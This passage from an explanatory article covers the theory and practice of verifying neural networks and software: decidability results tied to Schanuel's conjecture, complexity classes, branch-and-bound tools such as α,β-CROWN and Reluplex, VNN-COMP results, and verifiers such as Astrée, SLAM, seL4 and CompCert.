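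A query can then use logarithms to express multiplication, because for positive numbers c = a · b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. It treats zero and negative numbers as separate cases. With logarithms and multiplication, a query can also express the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for "there is" statements about this function would be enough to answer Tarski's question.

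The converse depends on τ, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, this theorem does not rule out that verification is decidable even if Tarski's richer theory is not.

### Schanuel's conjecture

Numerical calculation alone cannot decide every query about a sigmoid network, because it cannot confirm that two numbers are equal. Suppose a query asks whether the network outputs exactly 0 on a particular input. A computer that calculates more and more digits of the output will eventually reach a non-zero digit if the output is not 0, but if the output is 0, it will produce only zeros and can never stop unless it has some other way to prove equality.

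Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected equalities of this kind. Its version for real numbers concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no sum of rational multiples of them is 0 unless every multiple is 0. The conjecture is that at least n of these numbers and their exponentials satisfy no common polynomial equation with integer coefficients, apart from trivial ones such as 0 = 0. For example, 1 and e are linearly independent, and their exponentials are e and eᵉ, so the conjecture implies that no nontrivial equation of this kind connects e and eᵉ.

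Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if the real version of the conjecture is true. They also proved that a yes answer is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so anyone who finds the algorithm Tarski asked for and proves it correct will also have proved that weaker form.

In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof of the conditional result. Assuming the real version of Schanuel's conjecture, they show that a simple set of axioms proves or refutes every statement about the real numbers with eˣ. The axioms include the usual rules for ordered fields, that every bounded set definable by a formula has a least upper bound, that e⁰ = 1, and that eˣ is its own derivative. An algorithm could then decide any such statement by listing all proofs from these axioms until it found one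 of the statement or its negation.

Both questions appear to be still open as of late 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still presents the decidability of the real numbers with eˣ as a conjecture. The main theorem in D'Aquino and Eterović's *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) still assumes Schanuel's conjecture.

Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture used in this subject, in October 2026. The argument that the exponent for networks with few inputs must grow in proportion to the number of inputs relied on this hypothesis, so if the report is correct, that lower bound is no longer supported. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness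 proofs don't use the hypothesis.

### Networks that can multiply

Some non-linear activations leave verification decidable but probably make it harder than NP. Take a network whose neurons can square their input. Since

x · y = ½ · [(x + y)² − x² − y²],

it can also multiply, and so it can evaluate any polynomial. Asking whether its output can be 0 then means asking whether a polynomial has a real root.

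This problem is complete for the complexity class ∃ℝ. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines ∃ℝ as the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given formula, built from polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The class contains NP, because such a formula can restrict each variable to 0 or 1 and then express a 3-SAT formula. It lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

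Whether ∃ℝ is larger than NP is unproved, but most researchers expect it to be. The argument that put ReLU verification in NP fails here. A linear program with a solution always has one of polynomial length, but the equations

x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂², …, xₙ = xₙ₋₁²

force xₙ to be 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 100, this number has more than 10²⁹ binary digits. The equation x² = 2 has no rational solution at all.

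Wurm proved in 2023 that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for many non-linear activations. According to Bournez and colleagues, the known results cover semi-algebraic activations, which are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, and analytic ones, which are defined by power series. Tarski's original algorithm still decides every query for semi-algebraic activations such as squaring. For activations built from exponentials, ∃ℝ-hardness is only a lower bound, so the problem could be much harder.

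Periodic functions can make such problems undecidable. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for networks with sine activations, it is undecidable whether some choice of weights fits the given training data. The sine function is 0 exactly at the whole-number multiples of π, so formulas that combine it with multiplication can single out the whole numbers and express Hilbert's tenth problem. For sigmoid networks, it is an open question whether training is decidable, and this is equivalent to whether "there is" statements with eˣ are decidable.

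### Allowing a tolerance

The difficulty with exact equality disappears if we accept either answer in borderline cases. *Iterated Narrow Networks* defines a δ-robust query, for a given tolerance δ > 0, as follows:

- The answer must be yes if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the forbidden set.
- The answer must be no if every output is more than 2δ away from it.
- Between these cases, either answer is acceptable.

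If outputs of at least 10.5 are forbidden and δ = 0.01, a verifier must report a network that can output 10.49 and must pass one whose outputs all stay below 10.48.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that this problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with any of the usual smooth activations, including sigmoid, tanh and GELU. The activation must be continuous, non-polynomial and computable in polynomial time, and it must be smooth near some point where its slope is non-zero. An algorithm must also be able to compute a limit on its steepness over any bounded range in polynomial time.

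The problem is in NP because rounding no longer changes the answer. If each layer enlarges an error by at most a factor of 8, then 100 layers enlarge it by at most 2³⁰⁰, and 300 extra binary digits offset this. A rounded input of polynomial length can therefore serve as the proof of a yes-answer. The checking algorithm computes the output with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 3δ/2 of the forbidden set. The result is at most 5δ/4 away in a yes-case and more than 7δ/4 away in a no-case.

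The NP-hardness proof imitates ReLU networks of width 4 with smooth neurons. In each layer, four neurons carry the four stored numbers forward. A smooth function is almost straight on a small enough scale, so a neuron can pass on a number x nearly unchanged by computing, for example, tanh(0.01x)/0.01, which gives 0.499996 for x = 0.5. Two more neurons approximate the ReLU, bringing the width to 6. The earlier ReLU networks for 3-SAT can output 0 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise always output at least ½. With δ = 0.1, an approximation error of 0.025 keeps these two cases separate.

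A tolerance therefore makes verification decidable for these smooth networks, but not easy.

### Numbers with a fixed number of bits

A network with d inputs of b bits each has only 2^(db) possible inputs, and a verifier can run the network on all of them. This works for any activation that the computer can evaluate, because the program computes a rounded value of eˣ by a fixed procedure, so Tarski's problem does not arise. But there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images with 784 pixels of 8 bits each, which is too many to check.

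Verification remains NP-hard with 3-bit integers, which range from −4 to 3. If the query limits each input to the range from 0 to 1, only 0 and 1 are allowed, so the reduction from 3-SAT no longer needs a gadget to exclude ½. The "or" gadget, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), works as before. We can then combine the clause outputs two at a time with ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if a and b are both 1, until one number remains. All intermediate results stay within the range from −4 to 3.

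The problem is also in NP if a given input can be checked against the query in polynomial time, since an input that violates the specification is then a short proof. Yet Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. Isac and colleagues cite this as a big gap between real implementations and the ideal mathematical network.

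The two results are compatible if numbers can be much longer than the query that describes them. When the bit width is written in binary, 20 digits are enough to specify million-bit numbers, and a single input is then too long to serve as a short proof. Writing the step limit in binary had the same effect for iterated networks. PSPACE-hardness is therefore weak evidence about networks with 8-bit numbers, where a violating input is always short.

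### Transformers that read words of any length

A transformer that can read words of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, even at fixed precision. Whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one word is undecidable in exact arithmetic, and remains so if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the word's length. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable if the number of bits is fixed.

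The first case is an encoder that rounds its numbers, uses softmax or hardmax attention, and has position encodings that repeat after some period p. If p = 4, removing a piece of the word whose length is a multiple of 4 leaves the position encoding of every later letter unchanged. Because of the rounding, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any sufficiently long word contains such a piece whose removal also leaves the output unchanged. An encoder that accepts any word therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so deciding whether it accepts any word is in NEXP.

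Sälzer and colleagues prove NEXP-hardness only for encoders with arbitrary position encodings. The proof uses tilings with n rows, where n is written in binary, and the encoder has to reject words that are too long. This requires positions that stay distinct up to n(n + 1)/2. Repeating encodings would therefore need an exponentially long period, and Sälzer and colleagues count the period as part of the encoder's size.

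*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves EXPSPACE-completeness for transformers that attend to one position at a time and have no position encodings. A mask can restrict their attention to earlier or later positions. If several positions tie for the highest score, a fixed rule selects the first or the last.

This is enough to check a counter written into the word itself, such as

0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#.

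Each # attends to the most recent earlier # and checks that the counter has gone up by 1. With N-bit counters, 2ᴺ such blocks form one row of a tiling. A tile can then attend to the most recent earlier block with the same counter value, which is its neighbour in the previous row. A transformer of size polynomial in N can therefore check the record of a Turing machine with 2ᴺ squares of tape.

Some transformers of this kind, with a size polynomial in n, accept no word shorter than 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 6, this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ letters. The lower bound holds even when the arithmetic uses only whole numbers with a fixed number of bits, but it depends on layers being able to select the most recent match. If every layer looks only at earlier positions and selects the first match instead, the problem is in NEXP.

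| Fixed-precision transformer | Does it accept some word? |
|---|---|
| Repeating position encodings, softmax or hardmax | In NEXP |
| Arbitrary position encodings | Decidable and NEXP-hard |
| No position encodings, masks, attention to one position | EXPSPACE-complete |
| The same, but always the first match among earlier positions | In NEXP |

As with the binary step limit for iterated networks, the hardness results in this table rule out polynomial-time algorithms even if P = NP.

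### Counting violations

With finitely many possible inputs, we can also count the violations to find how often the network fails on a random input. #P is the class of problems that count the short, quickly checked proofs of a yes-answer. Counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula is #P-complete. In the 3-bit network above, every satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violation, so counting violations is #P-hard.

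Counting violations can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause in a formula has only two literals, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a satisfying assignment, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments is still #P-complete. The same is true of finding and counting violations in networks that encode such formulas.

Bournez and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete for ReLU networks of width 3 if only inputs that encode an assignment are considered. Deciding whether more than half of these inputs are violations is complete for the related class PP. Both questions remain open for narrow networks whose inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, where the gadget for rejecting invalid inputs fails to reject some of them.

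Estimating the share of violations is much easier than counting them exactly. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs usually gives that share to within one percentage point. But if a formula with 100 variables has just one satisfying assignment, as it may, the corresponding network has one violation among 2¹⁰⁰ allowed inputs, and random tests will almost certainly miss it.

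## How do network verifiers cope with exponential worst cases?

Complete verifiers for ReLU networks compute bounds that cover many activation patterns at once, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too weak. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, but many queries about trained networks need few cases. In the field's 2026 competition, the best verifier settled 94% of the main queries, with average time limits between 20 seconds and 20 minutes.

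### One ReLU and one split

The method is called branch and bound, and a small network is enough to show every step:

y = ReLU(2x1 − x2) − 2 · ReLU(x1)

Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the forbidden outputs be those of at least ½.

1. **Bound every neuron.** The second ReLU receives x1, which lies between 0 and 1. The first receives s = 2x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 2.
2. **Drop the stable ReLUs.** The second ReLU is always active, so the verifier replaces it with x1. Only the first is unstable.
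3. **Relax the unstable ReLUs.** Let z be the output of the first ReLU. The verifier replaces z = ReLU(s) with the inequalities z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ ⅔(s + 1). On a graph of z against s, these enclose a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The ReLU itself follows the two lower sides.
4. **Bound the output.** The third inequality gives y ≤ ⅔(2x1 − x2 + 1) − 2x1 = ⅔(1 − x1 − x2), which is at most ⅔. This doesn't rule out an output of ½.
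5. **Split.** If the ReLU is active, z = s and y = −x2. If it is inactive, z = 0 and y = −2x1. Neither is ever positive, so the network is safe.

For a weighted sum s between l and u, the upper side of the triangle is z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). The triangle contains every correct pair (s, z), so the bounds are sound. But it also contains wrong pairs such as s = 0, z = ⅔, which made the bound in step 4 too weak. Interval arithmetic alone would have given an even weaker bound of 2.

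If the bound in a branch is too weak, the verifier splits that branch again on another unstable neuron. Once it has fixed every ReLU in a branch, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete. A network with k unstable neurons produces at most 2ᵏ final cases, regardless of how many stable neurons it has.

Verifiers usually also search directly for a violation by repeatedly adjusting an input to move the output towards the forbidden set. If a network has few inputs, some tools split the range of an input instead of splitting a ReLU.

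### Bounds without linear programs

Solving a linear program for every branch is slow. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won every competition since 2021, uses a faster method, described in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). This method replaces the two lower sides of each triangle with the single bound z ≥ αs, where α is any number from 0 to 1. Each ReLU then has one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. The verifier substitutes these bounds from the last layer back to the first to get a bound on the output that is linear in the inputs.

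Take again f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. The first ReLU is stable, and the second outputs at least α(x − 1), so

f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 1).

With α = 0 or α = 1, this only shows that f(x) is at most 2. With α = ½, the right-hand side is 1 for every x, which is the true maximum of f. This single bound proves that f never reaches 1.1, whereas enumeration required refuting four patterns. α,β-CROWN finds good values of α by gradient ascent, much as training finds good weights.

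The β in the name is a multiplier that accounts for splits. In the branch where x ≥ 1, both ReLUs are active and f(x) = 2 − x. If we ignore the condition x ≥ 1, this formula can be as large as 2. But x − 1 is never negative in this branch, so adding β(x − 1) for some β ≥ 0 still gives a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the bound is (2 − x) + (x − 1) = 1.

Computing these bounds is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of branches simultaneously. Other tools reduce the number of branches. NeuralSAT, for example, uses a technique from Boolean satisfiability solvers. It records combinations of neuron states that it has found to be impossible and skips every later branch that contains one.

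### Why relaxations do not replace splitting

A tighter relaxation would have made the split in the first example unnecessary. Since neither input is negative, ReLU(2x1 − x2) is at most 2x1, so y is never positive. The triangle relaxation does not capture this because it relates z only to the sum s and not to x1 and x2 separately. α,β-CROWN can add inequalities called cutting planes to tighten its bounds.

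In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues took a range of image classifiers and solved exactly the best convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately. The resulting bounds closed little of the gap between the bounds from faster methods and the violations that attacks had found. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

Relaxing all the neurons of a layer together is stronger, but it also has a limit. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The network then outputs

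a − ReLU(a − b),

which is the smaller of a and b. This is always 0, because a or b always is. The first layer gives (a, b) = (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Linear inequalities that allow both of these points also allow the point halfway between them, (½, ½), and there the second layer outputs ½. So no verifier that relaxes one layer at a time can prove a maximum below ½, however accurately it describes each layer. Relaxing both layers together solves this example, but the problem returns if we insert enough layers that merely copy a and b. Splitting on the sign of x settles it immediately.

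Because verification is NP-hard, no polynomial-time relaxation can always give the exact maximum unless P = NP, so a complete verifier has to combine its relaxation with search.

### Reluplex on the aircraft networks

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, was the first tool to verify networks with hundreds of ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, which starts from a candidate solution that violates some of the inequalities and repairs them one by one. In Reluplex, the candidate may also violate an equation z = ReLU(s), and the tool repairs this by changing s or z. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

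Each of their 45 aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Here are the results for some of the ten properties:

| Property | Result | Average time | Average number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 safe, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours | 37,000 |
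| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 35 unsafe, 1 safe | 38 minutes | 10,400 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 safe | 11 minutes | 1,200 |
| The same (second version) | 42 safe | 5 minutes | 600 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |

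Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing time. For the first property, the splits were nested 47 deep on average, excluding timeouts. A full search tree of that depth has 2⁴⁷ branches, or about 10¹⁴, so the bounds had eliminated nearly all of them.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, in at most 93 seconds each.

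These networks are now easy to verify. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 standard queries about them, taking at most 116 seconds per query. One tool, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Part of this speed-up comes from better hardware, since all three tools ran on GPUs.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. α,β-CROWN won the main track in both of the latest editions. In 2025 it settled 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95% (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the number of benchmarks rose from 16 to 24, and it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks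 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second that year with 3,108.

The overall figure hides large differences between benchmarks. Nearly a third of the 2026 queries concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

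| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | about 100 s | 100 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
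| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table caused no timeouts, partly because some of its queries let only one pixel vary. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain softmax and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLUs.

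The 3-SAT networks use the same kind of construction as the NP-hardness proof, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, whereas the software verifier ESBMC had handled at most eight variables. These results are consistent with NP-hardness, since satisfiability solvers also handle formulas with 100 variables easily.

The percentages also depend on how the organisers of each benchmark chose their queries. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they removed queries that simple bounds can settle, so the verifiers would do better on randomly chosen images. The transformer benchmark also has hardly any unsafe queries. The tool ACT returned "safe" for all 200, but a tool that returned "safe" without checking would get the same result, and the competition penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

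Between the two editions, α,β-CROWN improved from 129 to 160 of 200 queries on CIFAR-100, but went from 125 to 123 on the transformers.

Even complete verifiers sometimes give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result or invalid violation for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT. They notice a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a violation, so they eventually want to require proofs of safety.

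### What makes a query hard

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the function the network computes. A tool called ReluSplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if s always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(s) is stable, but it equals

2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s),

which contains two unstable ReLUs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries in the ReluSplitter benchmark and PyRAT 35%. In 2026, on a different selection, they settled 100% and 78%.

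A larger set of allowed inputs makes the bounds on each neuron wider, and so makes more neurons unstable. Katz and colleagues measured the effect by testing local robustness around five inputs of one aircraft network. Two of these show different patterns as the allowed change δ grows:

| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | safe, 6 s | safe, 221 s | safe, 1,331 s | safe, 4,344 s | safe, 14,560 s |
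| Second input | safe, 7 s | safe, 656 s | unsafe, 1,168 s | unsafe, 977 s | unsafe, 2 s |

For the first input, a tenfold increase in δ made the proof more than 2,000 times slower. For the second input, the hardest queries were near the smallest δ that allows a violation, because weak bounds are enough to prove there is none when δ is far smaller, and violations are easy to find when it is far larger.

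Training matters too. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers, all trained to be robust in a way that verifiers can prove. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local robustness queries, and 5% timed out. The two networks with the most and the fewest timeouts had the same architecture:

| Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
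| 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The second network was easier to verify even though each pixel could change four times as much. It had been trained for these larger changes, and that training probably made more of its neurons stable. However, the network also classified far fewer images correctly.

### Memory as a limit on size

Larger networks can exhaust memory before time runs out, because the usual verifiers keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this data between two GPUs.

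The first method divides both the weights and the coefficients among GPUs. It bounded the output of a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights, and halved the memory needed per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. This was incomplete verification, with no splitting. In deeper networks the method has to use interval arithmetic for some neurons, and the bounds get much worse. For one six-layer network they were off by up to 792.

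The second method divides only the weights and reassembles each layer's weights when the verifier needs them. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It works with branch and bound, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a safety proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers from the competition. But during branch and bound, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, and neither method divides the slopes efficiently yet.

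## How is software verified despite Rice's theorem?

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that handles every program, always stops and is always right, so every successful method gives up at least one of these properties. Astrée, an analyser for flight-control code, sometimes warns of errors that cannot happen. SLAM, Microsoft's tool for device drivers, may run forever. People wrote the proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Many makers of critical software also forbid the kinds of code that are hardest to verify.

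### One check for any number of passes

Take the summing loop that CBMC had to unroll 1,000 times, but let n be any whole number and let integers have any number of digits:

```c
int i = 0, s = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s = s + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
assert(s != 11);
```

Bounded model checking can never finish here, because for every bound some n needs more passes. An invariant, which is a statement that holds before and after every pass through a loop, settles the question at once. The invariant 2s = i(i − 1) proves the assertion in three steps:

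1. At the start, i and s are both 0, and 2 · 0 = 0 · (−1).
2. Suppose that 2s = i(i − 1) before some pass. The pass adds i to s and 1 to i. Twice the new s is i(i − 1) + 2i = (i + 1)i, so the statement still holds for the new values.
3. If s were 11 at the end, i(i − 1) would be 22. But 5 · 4 = 20 and 6 · 5 = 30, so no whole number i gives 22.

Step 2 examines a single pass from an arbitrary state, so it covers every pass of every run.

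A statement can hold before and after every pass and still be too weak for this proof. For example, "s is not 11" fails step 2, because one pass from s = 10 and i = 1 gives s = 11. The program never reaches s = 10 with i = 1, but a proof has to show this. The stronger invariant rules that state out, since 2 · 10 is not 1 · 0. A solver can often check a proposed invariant quickly, but finding one is harder, and *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) notes that the problem is undecidable in general.

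### Astrée and false alarms

An analyser can always find some invariant if it considers only simple ones. This is the idea of abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser replaces the exact set of values a variable can have with a simpler set that contains all of them, such as an interval. Suppose that n is at most 1,000 again. The analysis of the loop then goes as follows:

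1. Before the loop, i and s are both 0.
2. After one pass i is at most 1, and after two passes at most 2. The analyser notices that the upper limit keeps growing and replaces it with infinity. This step, called widening, saves it from following all 1,000 passes.
3. The analyser goes through the loop body once more. The loop condition limits i to 999 there, so i + 1 is at most 1,000, and i always lies between 0 and 1,000.
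4. No condition limits s, so its interval runs from 0 to infinity.

If the loop body read entry i of a table with entries 0 to 999, this analysis would prove that the loop never reads outside the table. But the analyser would also raise a false alarm, warning that s might exceed the largest integer C can store, although s never exceeds 499,500. The analysis is sound and always stops, but it is not complete.

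Astrée, from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, uses this method to prove that C programs have no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved this automatically for the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The developers then extended Astrée to the A380.

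Making the analyser precise enough had taken work. An alarm doesn't show whether the error is real, so engineers have to investigate each one. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write that they must fine-tune the analysis to reduce the few initial false alarms to zero. In the example, letting the analyser compare variables as well as bound them would be enough. It could then find the invariant s ≤ 1000i, which each pass preserves because it adds at most 999 to s. This limits s to a million, well within the range of a 32-bit integer.

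Such tuning suits one family of programs and may not work for others. A successor, AstréeA, targets avionics software in which several tasks run concurrently. After four years of work, it could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, but "with many alarms", according to the French research agency ANR.

### SLAM, Terminator and searches that may not end

Instead of reporting a false alarm, a verifier can use it to improve the analysis. Ball and Rajamani built SLAM at Microsoft Research to check whether device drivers follow the rules for using Windows functions. One such rule is that a driver must never take a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. Here is a simplified driver:

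```c
do {
    lock();
    old = count;
    if (request_waiting()) {
        unlock();
        count = count + 1;
    }
} while (count != old);
unlock();
```

A tool like SLAM verifies it in four steps:

1. It builds an abstraction of the program that records only whether the driver holds the lock. The abstraction ignores all variables, so every condition may be true or false.
2. It searches the abstraction and finds a violation: the driver takes the lock, finds no request, repeats the loop and takes the lock again.
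3. It checks this run against the real code. Without a request, `count` still equals `old`, so the loop cannot repeat, and the run is impossible. (If it were possible, the tool would have found a real bug.)
4. It adds the fact "`count` equals `old`" to the abstraction and searches again. At the end of each pass, the driver now holds the lock exactly when the two are equal, which is also when the loop ends. No violation remains, so the driver is safe.

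The tool has found an invariant without any help from the programmer, and the proof covers any number of passes.

But the refinement may never end. Suppose a and b start at 0, one loop adds 1 to both any number of times, and a second loop then subtracts 1 from both until a is 0. To prove that b is also 0 at the end, a tool might rule out the runs with one pass using the facts a = 1 and b = 1, those with two passes using a = 2 and b = 2, and so on forever, even though the single fact a = b would be enough. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes this divergence as a known limit of the method.

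SLAM became the core of a Microsoft product, Static Driver Verifier. In practice, it also gives false alarms, but its second version reduced their share from 25.7% to under 4% for an older class of drivers. Microsoft made the tool a required check for Windows 7 drivers.

Researchers from Microsoft and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany built a related tool, Terminator, which tries to prove that programs halt. A loop must end if some whole number falls with every pass and cannot fall below 0. In the summing loop, n − i is such a number. Other loops need more than one:

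```c
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
    if (input()) x = x - 1;
    else { x = input(); y = y - 1; }
}
```

Neither x nor y falls in every pass, and x may rise. But over any series of consecutive passes, y falls if the program takes the `else` branch at least once, and otherwise x falls. To collect such quantities, Terminator repeatedly looks for a series of passes over which none of the quantities found so far falls, then tries to find a new one that does. If no such series remains, the loop always ends.

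Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) used Terminator to check whether 23 drivers of 5,000 to 35,000 lines always return control to Windows. They found eight bugs that could make a driver run forever. The analysis took between 5 seconds and 44 hours. Such a tool may also return "unknown", as they explain in *Proving Program Termination*.

### Proofs written by people

A verifier doesn't have to find a proof if a person writes one for it to check. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People can use them to prove that a program meets much more ambitious specifications than the absence of crashes, but this takes far more work.

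seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. Researchers in Australia proved that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. Their group, Trustworthy Systems, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the original proof covered 7,500, and that the proof has 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. Design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. Changing the kernel also takes a lot of work. Donaldson reports that updating the proofs for one new feature took about a person-year.

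A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave. Leroy proved in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the machine code the CompCert compiler produces behaves like the C program it came from. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 for the definitions of the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof. By 2011, the project had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler*.

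Testing provides good evidence that CompCert's proof made a difference. The seL4 website quotes researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs, using about six years of processor time on CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations.

### Rules that exclude difficult code

Programmers can also make verification easier by writing simpler programs. In 2006, Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten rules for critical code. They ban recursion, require a fixed limit on the number of passes through every loop, and forbid programs to request more memory once they have started. Bounded model checking is therefore complete for such programs, as it is for feedforward networks. (Holzmann exempts loops that are meant to run forever, such as the main loop of a controller.)

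Mauborgne notes in *ASTRÉE* that critical software often follows "restrictive production rules" because bugs in it have such serious consequences. These rules also let Astrée's developers tune it to one style of program. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the seL4 team likewise chose a kernel design that would keep the proof manageable.

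### Why real programs have findable proofs

These methods succeed because programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code works, and that reason is often close to a proof. The programmer of the driver above compares `count` with `old` to find out whether the driver has released the lock, and SLAM needs this fact. Similarly, a programmer writes `i < n` to keep `i` within a table, and the interval analysis uses the same condition.

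By contrast, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and halt if it finds one. Proving that it never halts means proving the conjecture. Rice's theorem covers such programs too, but the safety of a driver or an aircraft does not depend on them.

However, the reason may be hard to recover, because it may exist only in the programmer's head or depend on interactions among many parts of a large program, as in the software that AstréeA could not verify. The reason may also be wrong, in which case trying to write it down as a proof exposes a bug.

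### Invariants and proofs written by AI

If a program's proof mostly states exactly what its programmer had in mind, a language model trained on large amounts of code might be able to write the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that hallucinations do no harm here, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

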